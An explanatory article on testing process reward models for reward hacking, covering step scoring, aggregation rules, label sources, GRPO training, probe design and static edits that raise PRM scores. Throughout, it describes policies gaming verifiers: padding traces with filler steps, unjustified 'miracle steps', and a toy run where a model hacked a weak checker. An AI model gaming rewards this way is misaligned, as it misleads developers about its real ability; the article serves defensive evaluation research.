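# Reward-hacking probes for process reward models: what a PASS on one dataset shows

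## What is a process reward model, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A process reward model, or PRM, is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a piece of reasoning, most often a language model's written solution to a maths problem. Researchers also call it a step-level verifier. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers the two main uses of these scores. When the language model answers a question, a developer can use them to pick the best of several attempts or to steer a search. The developer can also use them during training, as the reward in reinforcement learning.

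The second use carries a particular risk. Reinforcement learning changes a language model so that it earns more reward, and a PRM's score is only an estimate of how good the reasoning is. If some kind of text scores well without being good reasoning, training can push the model towards that text. A reward-hacking probe is a test for this weakness. It puts pressure on the PRM's score and then checks, by independent means, whether the reasoning got any better. A verifier gets a PASS when the probe finds no exploit above a threshold that the tester declared beforehand. (Interpretability researchers use the word "probe" for a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activations. A reward-hacking probe is not one of those.)

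### Scoring a trace

The language model in training is called the policy. Given a problem $q$, it writes a trace: a sequence of steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ that ends in an answer. An outcome reward depends only on that answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward attaches to each step. In the notation of Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*,

$$r_i = \mathrm{PRM}(q, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

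so the score of step $i$ depends on the problem and on everything up to and including that step, but not on what comes after it.

Line breaks determine where one step ends and the next begins. Qwen, the model team at Alibaba, recommends splitting a solution at double line breaks before passing it to its PRM, while the example code from Skywork, another developer of open PRMs, splits at single ones. A policy can therefore influence how many scores its trace receives by changing where it puts line breaks.

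Qwen's model card for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B includes an example with real scores. On Friday, neighbours put 18 pink flamingos on Sue's lawn. On Saturday they paint a third of them white, and on Sunday they add 18 more pink ones. The task is to find how many more pink flamingos than white there are. The trace on the card gives 30, but the right answer is 24, because 12 pink flamingos remain after Saturday and there are 30 after Sunday, against 6 white.

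| Step | Content | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts with 18 pink flamingos on Friday | Correct | 1.000 |
| 2 | Paints 6 white, then counts 18 pink and 6 white | Wrong: 12 pink remain | 0.190 |
| 3 | Adds 18 pink, giving 36 pink and 6 white | Carries the error forward | 0.977 |
| 4 | Subtracts 6 from 36 and answers 30 | Wrong answer | 1.000 |

The PRM detects the mistake but gives a perfect score to the step that states the wrong answer. A likely reason is that it wasn't trained on text that follows an error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built this model, and their paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describes a labelling procedure that discards every step after the first wrong one.

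### From step scores to one score

To compare whole traces, a developer needs an aggregation rule that turns the step scores into a single number, and the choice of rule matters a good deal. The table applies the five common rules to the flamingo trace, to the same trace with one superfluous step added just before the answer (assumed to score 1.0 and leave the other scores unchanged), and to an imaginary correct trace with four steps at 0.9 each.

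| Rule | Flamingo trace | With one filler step | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Sum | 3.17 | 4.17 | 3.60 |
| Last step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The last-step rule scores the wrong trace above the correct one even without padding. The sum ranks them correctly at first, but ranks the wrong trace higher once it has some padding. Under the mean, padding raises the wrong trace's score, but never above the score of its best step. Padding doesn't raise the minimum or the product, but under either rule one undeserved low score is enough to give a good trace a low score overall. The product also falls as traces get longer.

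All five rules are in use. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses the product, interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the minimum. Skywork ranks answers by the mean. The sum arises naturally in reinforcement learning, where a policy is trained to maximise its total reward across steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses PRM scores this way.

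### Where the step labels come from

A PRM learns from traces with a label on each step, so two PRMs of the same design can measure different things if their labels come from different procedures.

The most direct way to label steps is to have people do it. Lightman and colleagues had people mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but misleading. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

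Human marking is expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with sampling. To label a step, they cut the trace off after that step, have a second language model (the "completer") finish the solution eight times, and compare the eight answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A label based on this potential depends on the completer and the difficulty of the problem as well as on the step, so it doesn't always match whether the step is correct. If the flamingo trace is cut off after its faulty second step, and three of eight continuations recount the birds and reach 24, that step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1, even though it is wrong. A sound first step on an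 olympiad problem gets a 0 if the completer is too weak to solve the rest.

Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. A PRM proper judges whether the current step is correct, whereas a value model predicts future success, and training on labels from sampled continuations produces something close to a value model. They compared label sources on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a trace or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed traces and accuracy on sound ones. A PRM trained on 860,000 traces labeled by sampled continuations had an average F1 of 40.1. Training on the same traces with labels from a large language model judge gave 46.5, and training on human labels from PRM800K gave 56.5 with less than a third of the data. The comparison between sampling and the judge is cleaner, because the human-labeled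 set contains different problems and traces.

The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight finished answers. Average accuracy was 65.9% for sampling, 65.3% for the judge and 64.9% for human labels. I wouldn't draw much from gaps this small, particularly as a majority vote over the eight answers beat all three with 66.2%. But the reversal fits the distinction, because a model that predicts success should do relatively well when only the final answer counts.

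The label type also affects which aggregation rule makes sense. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, a product or a minimum is suitable. If each score already forecasts the final result, multiplying the scores counts the same evidence several times, and the last score is the best informed. Zhang and colleagues tested this on answer ranking and found that using the last score worked best for PRMs with sampled labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs with other labels.

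Four families of open models recur in the research on exploits:

- Math-Shepherd predicts whether a step can still lead to the right answer, having learned from hard labels over eight continuations.
- The RLHFlow PRMs predict the same thing. RLHFlow trained them from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with Math-Shepherd's method of labelling.
- Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimates the probability of eventual success at each step, according to Tiwari and colleagues.
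- Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B predicts whether the step itself is correct. Its training data kept only traces on which sampled continuations and a language-model judge agreed about where the error was.

Even for a single model, there is no settled rule for turning step scores into a trace score. Tiwari and colleagues use Skywork's last step score, while Skywork itself uses the mean. A trace score of 0.9 therefore tells you little unless you know which rule produced it.

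These four families produce their scores directly. Many newer PRMs are generative, which means they write a critique before labeling the steps. *TIPS*, a training method from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), produced a generative PRM with 4 billion parameters. It scores 85.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

### Training on the scores

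In reinforcement learning, the policy generates traces for a batch of problems, and a reward function scores them. An update to the policy's parameters then makes high-scoring traces more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most training methods also penalize the policy for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy of itself.

A widely used recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage" relative to the group:

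$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers to one problem get PRM scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.245, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. The calculation doesn't take correctness into account, so the policy would move towards the highest-scoring answer even if all four were wrong.

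GRPO also works with an outcome reward alone, but then every step of an answer receives the same credit, and if all the answers in a group are wrong (or all are right), their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *VeriGate* (2026) gives these two limitations as its reason for adding step-level rewards. In the step-level version of GRPO, the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. An extra step therefore increases this sum whenever it scores above the group's average, even if the solution didn't need it.

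Training on a PRM's scores can make a model more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using Math-Shepherd's scores to reward each step of its solutions. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on the school-maths benchmark GSM8K, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH.

Ranking finished answers tests a PRM much less severely than reinforcement learning does. In best-of-N selection, a fixed policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the PRM scores highest. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM this way, solving 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Because the policy never adapts to the PRM, a blind spot matters only when the policy happens to produce a trace that falls into it.

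Rough arithmetic shows why a rare exploit can do more damage in training than in ranking. If one trace in 10,000 contains a trick that earns a wrong answer a top score, then ranking 64 answers to each of 500 problems involves 32,000 traces, of which about three contain the trick, and they spoil at most three problems. The *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 answers to each of some 144,000 questions. At the same rate, one pass over those questions would yield 9.2 million traces and over 900 instances of the trick, even if the policy stayed fixed. Training also makes the trick more common, because each instance gets a large positive advantage. Good results in ranking therefore don't show that a PRM is suitable for training, and Gao and colleagues found PRMs that did well in ranking but did harm in training.

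### Proxy, reference and hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, which here is the PRM's score under some aggregation rule. The developer wants good reasoning, but nobody can measure that directly, so a test needs a reference reward. This is an independent measure of what the proxy is supposed to track, such as a check of the final answer against a known solution. The reference can also be wrong. For example, a trace sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty steps and still passes an answer check.

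Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Informally, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Formally, let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

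$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one reward and lowers the other. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but loses on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, although the proxy still omits the kitchen.

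This standard is strict because one reversal anywhere in the set makes a pair hackable, however unlikely training is to find it. Over the set of all stochastic policies, only trivial pairs are unhackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition that starts from a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy. For a PRM, the natural base policy is the language model before training.

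Both definitions require the true reward to fall, but a stall is bad enough for someone deciding whether to train on a PRM. If the PRM's score climbs for a thousand updates while the share of correct answers stays flat, the policy has learned only to raise that score. It therefore makes sense to count any rise in the proxy as reward hacking if the reference stalls or falls.

An exploit makes this possible. It is a trace, an edit or a habit of writing that earns more proxy reward than its quality warrants. The flamingo trace is a small exploit under the last-step rule, because it gets a perfect score for a wrong answer. Nobody designed it to fool the PRM, and a policy in training doesn't need to design an exploit either, since it only has to write something similar once and be rewarded for it.

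## How is a reward-hacking probe built, and what decides PASS or FAIL?

To build a reward-hacking probe, the tester has eight things to settle. The table shows them for an invented probe.

| Part | Choice in the invented probe |
|---|---|
| System under test | One PRM with its own prompt format and score reader, and the minimum as aggregation rule |
| Source of pressure | GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter policy on the PRM's scores |
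| Problems | 2,000 held-out competition problems |
| Reference reward | The final answer, checked against a known solution |
| Statistic | Rise in the share of traces the PRM accepts, minus the rise in the share with a correct answer |
| Threshold | FAIL if the statistic exceeds 0.10; no PASS unless acceptance rises by at least 0.10 |
| Controls | One run on a reward with a planted flaw, one on the answer check itself |
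| Stopping rule | 300 updates, whatever the curves look like |

The tester fixes the last four before the run, because someone who picks a threshold or stopping point after seeing the curves can usually find one that gives the verdict they hoped for.

This is a closed-loop probe because it trains a policy. A static probe has the same parts but trains nothing. It applies pressure by editing traces or searching for new ones, then scoring the results.

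### The system under test

A PRM's trace score depends on the model's weights, the prompt format, the score reader (the code that extracts step scores from the model's output) and the aggregation rule. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, count the aggregation rule as part of the audited system. They searched over edits to correct solutions and found dozens of exploits in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when the trace score was the mean of the step scores, but only one when it was the minimum. A PASS or FAIL therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt format, score reader and aggregation rule.

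Readers are easy to get wrong because PRMs differ in small ways. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reader wraps the trace in the model's chat template and takes a probability at a special marker after each step. The model card for *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step* describes a similar marker, but with a plain layout of question followed by solution instead of a chat template. The RLHFlow reader appends a question after each step asking whether the step is correct, then compares the probabilities of a plus sign and a minus sign.

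Shihab and Afrin ran into this problem with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. Their common reader couldn't parse the model's step scores and returned zero for the original trace and every edited version, so no edit could raise the score. The raw output listed no exploits under either the mean or the minimum, and a largest gain of 0.000. Taken at face value, these results made Skywork the most robust PRM in the study. Exploits from the other two PRMs also appeared to have no effect on it, for the same reason. They spotted the fault, left the zeros out of their results and documented the failed run in an appendix. They write that a valid audit would need a reader built for that model, evidence that the reader gives varying scores on documented examples, and a complete rerun.

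This check takes almost no effort. Qwen's model card gives the scores for the flamingo trace, and a score reader that can't reproduce them isn't ready for use. Checking only that the scores vary is too weak a test, because a reader that took the probability of the wrong class would pass it while giving the faulty second step 0.810 and the sound first step 0.000.

### Pressure and problems

Optimisation pressure in a static probe is easy to count. Shihab and Afrin tried 45 edited versions of each trace under each aggregation rule (five starting edits and 40 mutations of them). In a closed-loop probe, the number of updates measures the pressure only roughly, because the learning rate, the number of answers per group and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy all change how far each update goes. The rise in the proxy reward is a better measure because it reflects the combined effect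 of the updates.

The reference reward must be able to both rise and fall on the chosen problems. If the policy already solves 98% of them, the reference reward can barely rise even when the policy improves, so a rising proxy will look like hacking. The problems should also be new to the PRM. Shihab and Afrin took theirs from the training split of GSM8K, and they warn that the solutions may have appeared in the PRM's pretraining data. They also needed traces with correct answers to start from, so only 107 of the 120 problems they sampled were usable in their larger run.

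### Why the verifier's own score cannot supply the verdict

Training exists to raise the proxy reward, so a rise is what one expects whether or not the policy is improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make this point exact. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check accepts or rejects each response. They use three quantities:

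- Acceptance, $p$, is the probability that the verifier accepts a response.
- The hacked share, $q$, is the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong.
- Correctness, $p_G$, is the probability that a response is right.

They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, which gives

$$p_G = p(1-q)$$

Suppose acceptance rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the hacked share grows from 0.10 to 0.40. Correctness then falls from 0.54 to 0.48. The average reward is just $p$, so it shows a gain of 0.20 and no sign of trouble. In general, correctness falls whenever

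$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots denote rates of change during training. The left side is what the policy loses as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is what it gains from rising acceptance.

Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share can't, in general, be found from the training logs alone. Their argument compares two worlds with the same prompts, verifier, starting policy and training algorithm. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other some are wrong. The training algorithm doesn't use correctness, so it produces the same distribution of logs in both worlds. An alarm based only on the logs therefore goes off equally often in each, and longer logs from the same verifier don't help.

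They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to show how severe this can get. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong earlier. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but correctness was only 2.2%, so the hacked share was about 98%.

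A PRM gives a graded score, so a tester using these measures has to choose a cutoff above which a trace counts as accepted. PRMs also reject some correct traces, contrary to the assumption above, so counting accepted errors trace by trace is safer than inferring them from the two averages.

### Choosing the reference reward

In mathematics, the usual reference is a check of the final answer. This check is easy to run and leaves little to dispute, but it does not assess how the policy reached that answer.

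Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied correct answers with unsound reasoning. They use "miracle step" to describe a jump to a correct answer without a valid derivation. In one trace, a model must find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed attempts, it writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks it only for $n = 1$ and declares it the unique solution. Memory seems to partly explain these steps. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

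Checking a solution's reasoning as well as its answer can greatly lower a model's measured ability. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on answer checks alone made 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students. It solved 26.7% of the problems when only solutions with sound reasoning counted, 31.2 percentage points lower than when only the answers were checked.

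Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct answers that models reached by guessing, numerical search or a similar shortcut instead of the intended derivation. The rate was 2.2% on common maths problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Across frontier models, shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of credited answers. A tester who moves to harder problems to give the policy room to improve therefore also gets a less reliable answer check.

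The automatic judge behind these rates misses some reward hacking and also flags some clean solutions. Ren and colleagues describe the rates as lower bounds because the judge finds only about 61% of the cases that experts confirm. But on the solutions that experts labelled, the judge flagged 32.4% and the experts 35.2%. Together with the 61%, these figures imply that about a third of the judge's flags were on solutions the experts considered clean. So the rates aren't quite lower bounds. The total may be close to the truth, but the verdict on any single trace is unreliable.

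Not every shortcut exploits a PRM, either. In one of their examples, the model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It takes the sixth root and searches nearby until a sequence fits. Each step may well be true, so high scores from a PRM that evaluates the correctness of steps would be justified. A good PRM should, however, give a miracle step a low score.

An answer check can produce a false PASS or a false FAIL. If the policy learns to jump to remembered answers and the PRM rewards the jumps, proxy and reference rise together and the probe misses the exploit. If the policy instead starts to justify answers it used to guess, its reasoning improves while its accuracy stays flat, and the probe falsely reports an exploit. The second case is realistic, since miracle steps fell by 71% when Mang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for sound reasoning.

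A stronger language model can read the whole trace and is sometimes more accurate than a fixed rule. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model-based judge with a benchmark's own rules on about 1,000 recorded attempts by computer-use agents, which operate programs by clicking and typing. The judge and the rules disagreed 71 times. A person reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with the judge on 48 of them.

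A single judge may miss the same errors as the verifier under test. This is a particular concern for a PRM like Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training labels came partly from a language-model judge. Using a similar judge as the reference would inflate its agreement with the PRM.

A panel of judges from different developers reduces the problem. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, a policy that really improved satisfies both its training verifier and an independent panel, but one that only learned to satisfy the verifier fails with the panel.

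Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such a panel from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A verifier set the training reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. The panel used the same rubrics but credited a criterion only if all three judges agreed that the answer met it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, both rewards rose together.

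Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. Its members' agreement with human graders ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 (macro-F1, out of 100), about the same as agreement among human graders. All three members worked from the same rubric, so they shared its omissions, and adding more judges who use that rubric won't remove them. Even after training with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without rubrics preferred the original one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

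*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) avoids this by giving two judges a reference answer and no rubric. The judges disagree on about 12% of items. The paper presents this as a sign that they score independently, which seems fair, but independent scores can still be inaccurate.

For a PRM, the ideal reference would be an exact oracle that computes whether each step deserves its credit. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) have one for explanations of access-control decisions, where a program can work out every valid reason. No comparable oracle exists for ordinary mathematical prose. For most PRM probes, I expect the best practical choice is an answer check on every trace plus a panel or human review of a random sample.

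### The statistic

Wan and colleagues show how a tester can compare proxy and reference in a closed-loop probe. During training, every attempt by the agent received two verdicts, one from the reward model that the policy was learning from and one from the benchmark's rules. Subtracting the rise in the second pass rate from the rise in the first leaves the part of the proxy's gain that the reference doesn't confirm:

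$$\text{gap} = (\text{proxy}_{\text{end}} - \text{proxy}_{\text{start}}) - (\text{reference}_{\text{end}} - \text{reference}_{\text{start}})$$

The same 8-billion-parameter model was trained on each reward for 75 steps in three settings (a browser, a slide editor and an operating system), and the results were averaged. All figures are in percentage points except those in the last column, which are average success rates on separate test tasks.

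| Training reward | Proxy gain | Reference gain | Gap | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |
| The rules themselves | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 30.2% |

CUAJudge has by far the largest gap. Its pass rate rose by 30 points, but the rules confirmed only five of them. Success rates varied across repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the gaps vary by a similar amount, the difference between SeekJudge's 4.2 points and the third judge's 2.9 isn't meaningful. Some of SeekJudge's gap may also not be hacking, because the human reviewer often agreed with a judge over the rules on another benchmark.

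Comparing gains rather than final levels removes constant differences in strictness. OS-Themis accepted 16.9 points fewer attempts than the rules did at the start and 13.9 fewer at the end, so it drifted 3 points in the policy's favour. The final levels alone would show only that it was cautious. In the table, training on OS-Themis gave about the same test success as training on CUAJudge, so a small gap doesn't make a reward useful.

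Subtraction makes sense here because both numbers are pass rates. A PRM's mean step score and an accuracy are on different scales, so a rise of 0.10 in one isn't equivalent to a rise of 0.10 in the other. The tester can avoid this problem by fixing a cutoff and counting accepted traces, as in the invented probe.

Averages can also hide exploits in a run that is improving overall. Mahmoud and colleagues use a finer statistic, the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they calculate what fraction of the criteria newly credited by the verifier all three panel members reject. In the medical runs, this rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one, even though the overall reward curves matched closely. Part of the rate is a selection effect, because a criterion that has just flipped to "satisfied" is more likely than most to be a verifier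 mistake. A rising rate is therefore stronger evidence of hacking than a high but steady one.

### The threshold

Shihab and Afrin define an exploit as an edit that turns a correct answer into a wrong one and raises the trace score by more than a threshold $\xi$. Their main counts use $\xi = 0$, so any increase qualifies, however small. They also report how the result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, under the mean, changes with the threshold:

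| Minimum rise in score | Share of 107 problems with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Any rise | 16.8% |
| 0.01 | 15.0% |
| 0.02 | 14.0% |
| 0.05 | 8.4% |
| 0.10 | 3.7% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% |

Whether the RLHFlow PRM passes or fails depends on the threshold. The search found hundreds of edits that raised its score, covering every type and size of edit in the study, but the largest rise was 0.005. The PRM therefore fails on every type and size if the threshold is zero, while none of the edits counts as an exploit at a threshold of 0.01.

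A sensible minimum for the threshold is the noise in the reader's scores, which the tester can measure by scoring the same traces twice under slightly different numerical settings. Above that minimum, the right threshold depends on the planned use. One that is reasonable for ranking finished answers may be too lenient for training, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. A rise of 0.005 can therefore still affect training if all the answers in a group have nearly equal scores.

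### The controls

If a probe finds nothing, either the PRM is robust or the probe was too weak. A positive control helps to tell these apart. The tester runs the same policy with the same budget on a reward with a known flaw. If the policy fails to exploit that flaw, its failure to exploit the PRM is weak evidence that the PRM is robust.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this principle in a testbed that injects chosen biases into a language-model judge to see when they trigger hacking. A tester could similarly modify a PRM to add a bonus to any step that contains a stock phrase such as "as we have verified". The planted flaw has to be able to raise the total reward under the aggregation rule in use. If that rule takes the minimum step score, the bonus has no effect unless the policy puts the phrase into its weakest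 step.

The flaw also shouldn't be too easy to find. In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, the prompt contained the exploit, and before reinforcement learning they had trained the model on a set of examples that was 30% hacks. Such a control shows that training can amplify an exploit the policy already produces, but not whether the same budget would uncover a rare one. It would be better to plant several flaws that differ in how often the starting policy finds them.

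A second control trains the policy on the reference reward itself. The gap is then zero by construction, and the run shows how much real improvement the budget allows. Wan and colleagues measured an improvement of 16.0 points. Arunkumar and colleagues trained on their exact reward, and the policy's true score rose from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and to 0.905 in another. If the reference reward stays flat even when the policy trains on it directly, a flat reference reward during training on the PRM isn't informative.

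Controls can also correct an explanation. Shihab and Afrin first thought that persuasive but false reasoning was raising the Qwen PRM's scores. They then replaced the persuasive edits with five mechanical ones, all of which changed the final number by 2. Two also added harmless filler, and the other three corrupted or removed part of the working. The search found 47 exploits, all from the two edits with filler, so the filler had raised the scores and the persuasive reasoning was unnecessary.

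### The stopping rule

Hacking can start late, so the length of a run can change its result. Moya and colleagues simulated training on a simple choice problem with three starting policies. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness and reward both improved. When 50% were wrong, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, so a tester who stopped before the decline would have seen only improvement.

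The policy's score also rose and then fell in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier. On HealthBench, an outside benchmark of health questions, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of updates, which should be at least as many as in the training run the developer plans. The rule can also allow an early stop once the gap is far above the threshold, as long as the tester writes this down beforehand and confirms the gap on fresh problems. Stopping early because the curves look good is never acceptable, since the reward model would then get a PASS even if the policy would have found an exploit later.

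### Reaching a verdict

Here are three invented outcomes for the probe described at the start. Acceptance is the share of traces that the PRM scores above a fixed cutoff.

| Run | Acceptance | Accuracy | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 → 0.70 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.24 | FAIL |
| B | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.02 | INCONCLUSIVE |
| C | 0.45 → 0.70 | 0.52 → 0.74 | 0.03 | PASS, if the policy broke the positive control |

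In run A, the PRM's acceptance rate rises a lot, but the share of correct answers barely increases. With 2,000 problems, and treating the four rates as independent, the 95% interval for the gap between these increases is about 0.20 to 0.28, above the threshold of 0.10. At the end, the PRM accepts 70% of traces but only 53% have correct answers, so at least 17% of all traces are accepted despite having wrong answers. The hacked share is therefore at least 17/70, or about 24%.

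Run B's gap is also below the threshold, but the run shouldn't count as a PASS because acceptance rose by only 0.02. The optimiser made so little progress that the probe never reached the high scores people aim for in a serious training run. Perhaps the learning rate was too low, or the penalty for drifting was too strong. The remedy is to fix the cause and run the probe again.

Arunkumar and colleagues report a real case of this. One of their rewards checked only whether the policy stated the right decision, not the reasons it gave. The policy reached the maximum reward almost immediately, so 137 of the 150 updates carried no learning signal. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714, a change smaller than its margin of error. The reward would have looked safe if judged only by this drop, even though it ignored the policy's reasons.

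Acceptance rises as much in run C as in run A, but accuracy rises by about the same amount. The interval for the gap is roughly −0.01 to 0.07. With 500 problems, it would have extended to 0.11, past the threshold, and the careful verdict would have been INCONCLUSIVE.

A PASS also requires more of the probe than a FAIL does. For a FAIL, the score reader and the reference have to be sound, and readers can then inspect the exploit even if the positive control didn't work. For a PASS, the probe must also catch a deliberately broken model, which serves as the positive control, and put enough pressure on the proxy.

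If the invented thresholds were applied to the computer-use agents, SeekJudge would get a PASS (assuming a successful positive control), CUAJudge a FAIL, and OS-Themis an INCONCLUSIVE because its proxy rose by only 7.9 points. This is only an illustration, because a tester must set the thresholds before seeing the results. Wan and colleagues report the gains, and Shihab and Afrin report counts, rates and score increases for each PRM, but neither group gives a PASS or FAIL verdict.

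## Can the verifier be fooled without training a policy?

Researchers have used static probes, which train no policy, to put PRMs under three levels of pressure. The mildest probes apply a fixed list of edits to every trace, regardless of how the edits affect its score. Stronger probes search through many edits to each trace and keep the ones that raise the score. The strongest use the PRM's gradients to optimise a string of tokens.

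### Rewording a trace and breaking its logic

Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench by having a language model edit ProcessBench traces in eight ways. Four of the edits keep the reasoning intact, so a sound PRM should ignore them. The other four break the reasoning, or its link to the question, and should lower the score. GPT-4o checked whether each edit had worked, and people inspected the cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in the trace score.

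| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in another problem's question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

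Changes in wording have little effect on either PRM. The logic-breaking edits lower both PRMs' scores, but by very different amounts. Changing the numbers in the question, while the solution still uses the old ones, lowers the score from Qwen's PRM by 0.85, which is most of the scale. Adding an invented assumption (the paper's example is "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20") lowers the score from Skywork's by only 0.15. The standard deviation there is 0.30, twice the average drop, so many traces' scores probably barely fell.

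The paper's text seems inconsistent with its table. The text describes Qwen's PRM as missing mismatches between the question and the trace, and Skywork's as having the opposite weakness. But swapping in a different question lowers Qwen's score by 0.32 and Skywork's by 0.20, so Qwen's PRM is more sensitive to this edit. The text's description fits only the edit that deletes the question. A figure caption also describes Qwen's PRM as missing invented assumptions, which seems inconsistent with a drop of 0.78. We can't tell which version is right without the raw scores.

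Comparing the two columns is also risky because Tiwari and colleagues use the minimum step score for Qwen's PRM and the last step score for Skywork's. A single low step score can lower the minimum, so some of Qwen's larger drops may come from the aggregation rule.

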